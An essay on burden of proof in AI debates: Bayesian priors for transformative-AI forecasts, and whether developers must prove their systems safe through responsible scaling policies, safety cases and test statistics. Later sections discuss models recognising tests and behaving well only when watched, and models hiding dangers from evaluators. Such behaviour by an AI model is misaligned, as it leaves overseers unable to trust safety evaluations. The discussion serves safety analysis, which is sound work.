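# The burden of proof in AI debates: forecasts of transformative AI, and who must prove safety

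## Two meanings of "burden of proof" in arguments about AI

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence in a dispute, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. People who argue about artificial intelligence use the phrase for two different questions. The first, about forecasts, is how strong the evidence must be before anyone should believe that AI will soon transform the world. The second, about safety, is whether the developer of an AI system must show that it is safe or somebody else must show that it is dangerous.

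The forecasts mostly concern transformative AI (TAI). Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), uses the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. He also describes a more specific target, PASTA (a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), which is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

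In the safety dispute, a responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which a developer makes further development or release of its models depend on risk assessments and safeguards. METR promoted the idea, and its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says an RSP should state what level of ability the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published safety policies for their most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

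Holden Karnofsky has taken part in both debates. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he says he helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

An answer to one question does not commit anyone to an answer to the other. Someone might give TAI a 2% chance of arriving in the next twenty years and still want a developer to prove that its next model will not help an amateur make a pathogen, because that danger does not depend on TAI. Someone else might think TAI more likely than not within ten years and oppose any duty to prove safety, on the ground that careful developers would stall while careless ones went ahead. Evidence alone should settle how confident to be in a forecast, but a rule about releasing AI systems also depends on how much harm would come from being wrong in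 each direction. Forecasts still affect which rule a person favors, since someone who expects very powerful systems soon will probably also expect worse accidents, but people who agree on a forecast can still disagree considerably about the rule.

### The legal root

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean several things. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, which draws on Black's Law Dictionary and a treatise on evidence, distinguishes two duties. A party with the burden of producing evidence must offer enough for a reasonable judge or jury to be able to decide in its favor. When deciding whether the party has done so, the judge gives that party every favorable inference the evidence allows. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the facts. If they cannot make up their minds, the party with that burden loses.

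The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how convinced the judge or jury must be. American civil courts typically require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", applies to some serious civil decisions, such as committing a person to a hospital against their will. The same claim can fail one standard and meet a lower one. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him over the killings.

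Some theorists put numbers on these standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the usual suggestions as a probability above 50% for the civil standard, around 75 to 80% for the intermediate one and perhaps 95% for the criminal one. Most legal scholars do not accept this approach, but it makes the standards easy to apply to debates about AI, where people already argue in probabilities.

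Deciding who carries the burden of proof is therefore separate from deciding how strong the proof must be. The rule "developers must prove safety" specifies only who carries the burden. Showing that a catastrophe is less likely than not is easy for a developer, but ruling one out beyond a reasonable doubt may be impossible.

Wexler and Effron (1984), in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, argue that the important word in "burden of proof" is "burden", and that "proof" misleads people. Their example is a traffic light that shows red and green at once. A sensible driver stops and goes on only after checking that the way is clear, so green has the burden of proof and red has the benefit of the doubt. They describe the burden of proof as "a technique for making decisions in the absence of proof", and argue that every burden on one side is a benefit to the other.

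They add that the notion never arises in science, because nobody forces a scientist to reach a conclusion before the evidence is conclusive. That is surely too strong, since scientists often argue about who has to prove what, but the point about forced conclusions does separate the two AI questions. A forecaster can answer "30%" without settling the question, whereas a company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, much as a court has to reach a verdict. The safety dispute is therefore more like a court case, and "burden of proof" is more of a metaphor in forecasting.

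### In forecasting, the burden comes from a prior

The metaphor stands for a prior probability, the probability a claim has before the evidence in question is considered. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and hardly any end up like Google, so the claim starts with a low probability and the founder has to explain what makes this company different.

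Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how much explaining the founder has to do. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

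A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 has prior odds of 1 to 999, so raising it to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999. Raising it to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, takes a ratio of 18,981. A claim that starts at 1 in 10 needs a ratio of only 9 to reach even odds. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still disagree widely about the claim because their priors were so different.

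Intuition is a poor guide to how much evidence should change a probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and an unrelated person's blood would match by coincidence 5% of the time. If the prior probability that the blood was the defendant's is 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, not the 95% that people might infer from the coincidence rate. A match is 20 times more probable if the defendant is the source, so the prior odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 5.

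The rule also explains the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Carl Sagan made it famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, though David Hume and Pierre-Simon Laplace had written much the same thing long before. Critics complain that Sagan never specified how much evidence counts as extraordinary, but the amount can be defined in terms of odds. An extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a likelihood ratio large enough to make up for it.

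Such evidence can look ordinary. Suppose that ten million people each hold one lottery ticket, and a newspaper that misprints the winning number one day in a thousand reports that a particular ticket has won. The prior probability that this ticket would win was one in ten million. If another ticket had won, the paper would have reported this one only if it made a mistake and happened to print this number out of all the wrong ones, which has a probability of about one in ten billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten billion, and the posterior odds are about a thousand to one in favor of the report. Readers are right to believe it, and this is consistent with the maxim because the report is very strong evidence.

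A claim can also sound extraordinary when the alternatives are just as improbable. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a pediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. That figure wrongly treated the deaths as independent. Even if it had been right, it could not have settled the case alone, because mothers also very rarely kill two of their babies. Both explanations entail the two deaths, so the likelihood ratio was one and the deaths alone did not change the prior odds of murder against natural causes. An appeal court later reversed the conviction. Anyone judging a forecast should likewise ask how probable the alternatives are before calling it wild.

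Forecasters rarely have a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 999. More often they have several weaker pieces, whose ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Three such pieces with a ratio of 10 each would give a combined ratio of 1,000. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, the prosecution wrongly assumed independence. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features of the suspected couple, among them a beard, a mustache and a yellow convertible, and got 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California threw out the conviction, partly because features such as beards and mustaches tend to go together. Similarly, three forecasts of TAI that all extend the same trend in computing power are much weaker evidence than three separate arguments.

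None of this determines the prior probability of transformative AI, which is what most of the disagreement is about. Karnofsky restates the common reaction that forecasts of transformative AI are "too wild" as several different priors, and asks how much evidence each would require.

### In policy, the burden is a default for action

A decision about release needs a probability too, but it also needs a limit, a point at which the risk becomes too high. The simplest way to get one is to compare the stakes. Let B be the benefit of releasing a system, H the harm if things go wrong, and p the probability that they do. Count holding the system back as zero. Release then brings B and carries an expected cost of p × H, so it is worthwhile when p is below B/H. If the harm is a hundred times the benefit, the limit is 1%. (If a disaster would also wipe out the benefit, the exact limit is B/(B + H),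 or 0.99% here, a difference that hardly matters when H is much larger than B.)

Theorists of legal proof derive their standards in the same way. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court should convict when the odds of guilt exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The threshold is a 90% probability of guilt if the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, and 50% if they are equally bad. Similarly, a 1% limit on the probability of harm from AI requires about 99% confidence in safety, which is stricter than the 95% that some theorists suggest for a criminal conviction. It is stricter only because of the assumed ratio of harm to benefit.

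With a limit and a precise probability, nobody would need a burden of proof. Trouble starts when the probability is vague. Suppose the limit is 1% and the best reading of the evidence is that the probability of harm lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. Under a "show danger" rule the developer may release the system unless someone shows that the risk is above the limit. Nobody can, so the system goes out. Under a "show safety" rule the developer must show that the risk is below the limit. The developer can't do that either, so the system stays in. With the same evidence and the same limit, the two rules lead to opposite decisions. They agree whenever the whole range falls on one side of the limit:

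| Probability of harm, given the evidence | "Show danger" rule | "Show safety" rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | Release | Release |
| 0.1% to 5% | Release | Hold back |
| 2% to 5% | Hold back | Hold back |

The default decides only in the middle row, where the limit lies inside the range.

A rational decision-maker could average over the range and compare the result with 1%, but the average depends on how they weight the values. Someone who treats every value between 0.1% and 5% as equally likely gets 2.55% and holds the system back. Someone who gives a 90% chance to 0.1% and a 10% chance to 5% gets 0.59% and releases it. If the evidence doesn't settle which of them is right, averaging leaves them disagreeing about the weights. One person can pick a set of weights and act on it, but a regulator facing two camps of experts needs a rule for what happens in the meantime.

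How often the middle row applies depends heavily on the stakes. A system that fails in one trial out of a hundred would still get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time, so a few hundred clean tests are reasonable evidence for a limit of 1%. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the limit drops to one in a million, and the same degree of assurance takes around three million clean trials, which would also have to resemble the situations in which the real harm might occur. For catastrophic risks, the evidence will therefore often leave the limit inside the range, and the choice of default will largely determine the decision. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky describes a similar "grey zone", in which a developer can no longer argue convincingly that the risks are low but nobody can yet persuade the wider world that they are high. He expects it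 to last a long time.

A probability alone also leaves open what kind of evidence should count. In a well-known legal puzzle, a bus runs down a color-blind woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The 80% likelihood that the bus was that company's is well above the civil standard, yet most people think she should not win on this figure alone. Some theorists regard that reluctance as a mere bias, but most have tried to justify it. A developer who argued that a new model would not cause a catastrophe because hundreds of earlier models had not would be relying on much the same type of evidence. That record is a reasonable basis for a prior, but a safety case must also give reasons specific to the new model. Until it was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic's policy required something similar, an "affirmative case", once a model passed a certain capability threshold (a level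 of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards) in automating AI research. The company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

The formula B/H gives a limit, but it does not determine who should lose when nobody can tell which side of the limit a system is on. Wexler and Effron regard every allocation of the burden of proof as a policy choice. Their example is the English law of nuisance, which governs harm that one landowner does to another. In 1629 a man driven from his home by smoke from a coal-burning brewery had to prove only the harm and the brewer's act, and the brewer could not plead that breweries were necessary. Over the next century the burden on complainants grew lighter still. Then industry arrived, courts came to regard economic development as essential, and from the mid-1700s they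 made complainants prove more and more. In 1752 a judge refused to stop a wall that darkened a neighbor's windows, reasoning that otherwise nobody could build on any vacant plot in the city.

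## How much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He expected many readers to find this too wild to believe, as he had at first. He explains this reaction by saying that a claim can seem very unlikely from some simple point of view, however good the arguments for it. For instance, someone who hears that college will be obsolete in ten years can reply that it has lasted for hundreds. How much evidence a forecast needs depends on which point of view people choose.

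Karnofsky applied several ways of setting the burden of proof to his own forecast. For three of them he relied on reports from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and he disclosed that he was its co-CEO. His role is a reason to check the reports' assumptions, which matter a great deal.

### The odds of living in a special century

The lowest prior comes from counting centuries. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the "most important century", in one sense or another, at 15 to 30%. The range follows roughly from his forecast. He gave TAI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it did, at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. The chance of both is about a third. He also gave at least an even chance that whatever replaced humans could build a stable, galaxy-wide civilization lasting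 billions of years, and the chance of all three is about a sixth.

Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and a randomly chosen one has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. By the odds rule, raising the probability from 1 in 10 million to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million.

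Karnofsky replies that this century is plainly not a random one. Anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years must also think that people alive today are among the very earliest, which makes it much more plausible that they live at an unusually important time. He suggests looking only at when a galaxy-wide civilization might begin. If it will begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or has a 10% chance of beginning within the next 100, then a given century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it begins. He admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176, and to get to 30% he needs a ratio of about 428.

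The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that anyone has evidence that strong. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he starts from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and calculates that reaching even 1 in 10 would take a ratio of about 10,000. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, under reasonable assumptions. The case for a special century consists mostly of informal arguments about the future, and he cannot see why they should be thousands of times stronger evidence than a well-run trial. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), he sets the prior by counting people instead of centuries. If a hundred trillion people will live after us, the prior that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and the required ratio rises to about 10 million.

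MacAskill also finds the claim that we live at the most influential moment ever "fishy", which he considers worse than improbable. People rightly believe their eyes when a shuffled deck comes out in some particular order, just as they believe a lottery result. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the more likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. People who conclude that they live at the most influential moment should similarly suspect their own reasoning, because this mistake is easy to make. MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to unify the country because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

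MacAskill roughly estimated in a 2019 post how strong such impressions are as evidence. Suppose people at the true hinge of history would certainly have apparent evidence of it, and people in one out of a hundred ordinary centuries would too. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. The same ratio raises Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, which is not far below the bottom of his range. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the prior. Karnofsky has already used humanity's early position in history to raise his prior, so he cannot use it again as evidence.

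None of this is directly about when TAI will arrive. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a given amount of resources could do then. A century could bring TAI without being the most influential, if people in it understood too little to steer the outcome. One reader objected in the forum discussion of Karnofsky's post that "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this century is the most important" are very different claims. An AI revolution as big as the industrial one might be followed by several more of the same size. That would make this century less likely to be the most important but would hardly change what anyone should do now. Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ and said he had given them different probabilities. He had discussed both because skeptics often argue that TAI would probably make this the most important century, that this is very unlikely,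 and that TAI must therefore be unlikely too.

That inference depends on how closely the claims are tied. Karnofsky's figures imply that TAI would have at least a one in four chance of making this the most important century. Somebody who accepts that link but gives the most important century a probability of only 1 in 1,000 has to put the probability of TAI this century at no more than 0.4%. It is easier to doubt the link, because a person can think that TAI is likely but expect its consequences to be smaller, or less permanent, than Karnofsky does.

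### How long people have been trying

A prior for TAI itself should come from something closer to the subject, such as how long researchers have tried and failed to build it. Davidson (2021) takes this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

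Davidson starts with a puzzle from Laplace. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed at the outset that every chance of a sunrise between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and derived the answer (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, the repeated event is another year without AGI. Researchers usually date the field from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2021 they had failed to build AGI for about 65 years. The rule gives a 66/67 chance of failing in the next year, 67/68 in the year after, and so on. Over 15 years the product is 66/81, which leaves an 18.5% chance of success. Davidson gets 20% because he counts 64 failures and looks 16 years ahead.

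He thinks this is too high, because Laplace's rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson therefore chooses a lower chance of success in the first year, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, after considering how long ambitious technologies tend to take and how rarely inventions transform work. His central value is 1 in 300, which implies an even chance of success within about 300 years. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance has fallen only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. Decades of failure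 greatly reduce the estimated chance of AGI only for someone who expected it to be easy. In this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Besides calendar years, Davidson also measures attempts by researchers' working time and by the computing power used to develop AI. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large share of all the effort ever made, and his central estimates rise to 8% and 15% respectively. He gives each of the three methods an initial weight of 30%, leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failures so far. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky gives the report's figure for 2060 as about 13%.

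The table shows the likelihood ratio that further evidence would need in order to raise these priors to Karnofsky's estimates.

| By the end of | Davidson's best guess (range) | Karnofsky's estimate | Ratio needed from the best guess | Ratio needed from the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | 1.3 | 11 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 6.7 | 32 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 | 38 |

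A ratio of 8 is a modest requirement. Two independent trials of the kind MacAskill describes would provide about that much evidence. The ratio needed may be even lower, because TAI could arrive without AGI. For example, a system that automated research would count as PASTA even if it could not do every other kind of mental work.

The method is weakest in the chance it assigns to the first year, which Davidson calls the most important input and sets largely by judgment. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of his method, called the framework useless because AGI never had a clear "first trial". Davidson argues that the length of a trial hardly matters if one chooses it together with the starting chance. For example, assuming a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years gives nearly the same forecast whether one counts trials in months or years.

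Another reader, responding to Davidson's summary in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, thought he was too pessimistic. People know that AGI is hard partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so a low starting chance may count those failures twice. Davidson conceded that hindsight might have affected his range, but he pointed out that a more optimistic starting chance can lower the forecast. If someone begins with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and applies Laplace's rule to the other 80%, the long run of failures raises that 20% to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

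### Growth and hype

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while PASTA might imply growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable ground for doubt, especially about forecasts of TAI by 2036. He answers that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, and that the last two centuries may be a pause. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, another of the Open Philanthropy reports, extends the long trend and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

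Roodman warns against relying on those dates. His model does not fully account for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution, and richer people have been having fewer children, which could slow growth unless robots replace workers. In a separate report on whether AI could push growth above 30% a year, Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. Economists also disagree about whether the historical data show steady acceleration or a series of different eras.

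One of Karnofsky's readers used the same history to argue the opposite. The world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3%, whereas in earlier times three doublings had generally brought faster growth. Karnofsky accepted that the slowdown was important. He said that economic trends alone would lead him to give a growth explosion this century perhaps a 5 to 10% chance, and that his higher figure came from evidence about AI. If neither TAI nor a growth explosion would happen without the other, that evidence needs a likelihood ratio between 18 and 38 to raise the probability of TAI to two thirds. This is more evidence than Davidson's prior requires, but far less than the prior from counting centuries requires.

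The record of AI hype raises the burden of proof less than people tend to assume. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts, which found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So experts were badly wrong about human-level AI once, early on, and did not repeat that forecast every decade.

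More broadly, Karnofsky complains that many of these objections are too general. Presumably somebody, at some time, will live in the most important century. If those people dismissed every claim that sounds wild or lacks an expert consensus, they would reliably reach the wrong answer unless they happened to have overwhelming evidence. The habit would seem to work well until then, since it gives the right answer in every other century. MacAskill's argument does allow strong evidence to prevail. But if people in the most important century would have only informal arguments about things that had not happened yet, requiring a ratio of 10,000 would just as reliably keep them from the right answer.

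### What the skeptics want to see

Besides citing low priors, skeptics argue that the evidence for short timelines is much weaker than it looks. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasters rely on stories and improvised models. Its main example is *AI 2027*, a forecast that combines a fictional account of the near future with predictive models. Expressing an intuition as a model does not make it better supported. The post's author compares such models to the budgets that city politicians draw up for a railway, in which supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions to get the numbers they want.

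The complaint about benchmarks is harder to answer. METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete cover a narrow range of work, mostly software, and the author considers many of the tasks unrealistic. Models are unusually easy to train to write code because computers can check it automatically, so progress in coding may be weak evidence of progress in other work. Companies can also train models on problems much like those in the tests. If models would score well whether or not they were close to doing a researcher's job, a high score has a likelihood ratio near 1, and a hundred such scores would barely change the odds.

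The author concludes from this that existential risk from AI is an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs, and asks for high-quality studies that other researchers have scrutinized and corroborated. A commenter replied that forecasts of short timelines carry no special burden, because leaving things as they are is also a decision that has to be made on the available evidence. The author answered that money not spent on AI could go to causes with proven benefits. That is a fair point about charity budgets, but it does not make TAI less likely. A forecaster who ignores everything short of a replicated study has chosen to stay at the prior, which is the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it.

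Failed predictions are another part of the case. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, lists several, including one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September at the latest. Failed predictions like his are a good reason to distrust the dates that AI executives give, but a weaker reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive.

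### Has the burden moved?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that people who rule out human-level AI in the next couple of decades now bear the burden of proof. She recalls that human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim that needed strong evidence. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036, the same figure that Karnofsky gave five years later. By 2025, even forecasters with a reputation for caution were talking about the next couple of decades. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* illustrates the shift. Its example of the long end of the debate is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

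Bayes' theorem makes this precise. The probability people reach after taking some evidence into account becomes their prior for the next piece of evidence. If the public evidence justifies 50% for human-level AI within twenty years, a skeptic who says 5% needs further evidence that is 19 times as likely if such AI doesn't arrive in that time as if it does.

Whether it does justify 50% is a separate question. A commenter on a forum post sharing Toner's article said that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. Another reader cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would lead to AGI. The survey is evidence against very short timelines, but much weaker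 evidence against Toner's position, because twenty years is long enough for researchers to find new approaches.

For PASTA, much depends on which parts of research AI can take over. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes the philosopher's account of a gradual feedback loop, in which thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems that handle coding and simple experiments first and perhaps more of the research later. Ord argues that coding may not be the bottleneck, because researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, spot the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. He thinks that even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills, progress might level off for lack of computing power.

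Davidson's framework excludes all evidence of this kind and counts only research effort and the failure so far to reach AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028, his 8% forecast for 2036 would fall to about 4%. Raising 4% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Suppose that AI came to lead a large share of the research at a leading company, and that this was three times as likely if PASTA was less than ten years away as if it was not. That alone would be enough to raise the forecast to Karnofsky's figure for 2036. Raising 4% to 50% would take a ratio of 24, and progress in coding is unlikely to provide evidence that strong if Ord is right about the bottleneck.

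## Should developers have to prove that their systems are safe?

In early 2023, outside testers were starting to check new language models for dangerous abilities. Some people thought a company should be free to release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. Akash Wasil (2023), in *Shifting the burden of proof*, called this a dangerous precedent. He wanted developers to supply evidence that their models were safe, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

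Wasil's first reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that the stakes are lopsided. Releasing a dangerous model could at worst end in human extinction, while holding back a safe one delays its benefits by a few years or decades. By the B/H formula, that justifies a very low limit on risk. His other reasons are more practical. Testers may never get good enough to find every danger, especially if a model has an incentive to hide it. Developers also have more money, more expertise and better access to their models than outside auditors do. Wasil compares developers to drug companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the manufacturer to run trials, report the risks and wait for approval before selling a new drug, rather than relying on auditors to find the dangers.

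*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a procedure in which a regulator lists the kinds of disaster that worry it and sets a risk limit for each, and developers must show that they stay below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI's help and for widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A regulator would also have to decide whether a limit applied to each model or to each year, since a hundred models that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

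Other industries already have to show that their products are safe. In the United States, the designers of a nuclear reactor must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Regulators often want evidence of safety even for infant cribs.

The most demanding version of the rule covers a whole technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted work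 on superhuman AI either suspended until somebody proved it safe or banned outright (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

No single company could meet this burden. Even an excellent safety case would fail if scientists remained divided about it. Evidence of safety also cannot guarantee public support, because people might accept that superintelligence would be safe and still not want it.

### What a clean test result is worth

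The figure of 300 clean trials for a 1% limit comes from a general rule. Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

After n tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with a higher rate would fail at least one of those tests more than 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests if the system never fails, and about 474,000 if it fails once.

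A failure rate per test also differs from the chance of a disaster. If a model complies with 1 in 100,000 requests for help with a weapon, and people make a million such requests, it will help about ten times. Most of that help might not lead to harm, but the tests alone cannot show this.

Even realistic tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in them as in real use. *Affirmative safety* cites evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Suppose that safe models always pass, that 80% of dangerous models fail at least one test, and that this model has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous. A clean result is then five times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so by the odds rule it lowers the probability of danger to about 2%. Lowering it from 10% to 1 in 100,000 would require tests that miss at most about 1 in 11,000 dangerous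 models. If dangerous models can recognize the tests and behave well in them, a clean result is hardly any evidence of safety.

### How a safety case could meet the standard

A safety case makes a very low limit on risk easier to support by breaking the claim into parts. Suppose a developer claims that its model has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of enabling a biological attack next year. It might argue that there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack, at most a 1 in 100 chance that such a group gets past the safeguards, and at most a 1 in 100 chance that the model's help then makes the difference between failure and success. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, the second number would be supported if skilled testers tried 300 times to defeat the safeguards and failed every time.

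A reviewer should check the multiplication carefully, because a group that can defeat the safeguards is probably more skilled than most, and the last number has to hold for groups like that. The argument also doesn't cover theft of the model by people who could then remove its safeguards. The developer would need a separate argument about its security, and the combined risk from both routes would have to be below the limit.

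*Affirmative safety* suggests several kinds of evidence for such a case. Behavioral evidence could come from a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice helps train an AI system on a task and an expert then checks whether the system has learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. Other evidence comes from inside the model. A regulator could give a developer 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they detect monitoring, and ask it to identify those models using only inputs on which all 100 give identical answers. Developers could also offer evidence about their training process, information security and emergency plans.

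Much of this evidence did not exist when the paper came out. The paper conceded that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that there was no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. But its approach treats ignorance as a source of risk. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Parts of the shuttle had eroded on earlier flights in ways its designers had not expected, and Feynman argued that surviving those flights did not guarantee surviving the next one unless engineers completely understood the problem.

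Evidence about how a model was trained may be especially important. Showing that a finished model is not deceptive means outwitting a capable system that may be trying to escape detection. Preventing deception during training may not require this, so a regulator that accepted only the results of outside tests could push developers toward the harder problem.

### Did responsible scaling policies put the burden on developers?

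When the first RSPs appeared in 2023, a critic who had worked on AI standards complained that they named dangerous abilities without setting numerical limits on risk. For example, a policy might require stronger safeguards once a model would let most people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon. Without a limit on the probability of catastrophe, nobody can say whether a model that let only 10% of them do so would be acceptable. The critic had asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely a model in Anthropic's next risk category was to cause human extinction in a given year, and several of their answers were above 1%.

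Nuclear reactors, by contrast, must meet a limit of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met it would damage a core about every 25 years. Designers have gone well beyond the limit, and the best operating plants are at about one per million reactor-years. Few reactors have ever failed, so engineers get these figures mainly by working out how parts can fail and in what combinations. They can do this because they understand reactors. The critic admitted that nobody understood AI models nearly as well, but he thought this was a reason for more caution, not an excuse for leaving out the numbers.

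In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) defended RSPs even though he wanted something much stricter. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause AI development immediately and resume only when it was clear how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe. But many people thought the risks were remote or manageable, and he expected them to agree more readily to a pause under specified conditions than to an immediate one. He said RSPs alone were not enough and regulation should almost certainly be stricter. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

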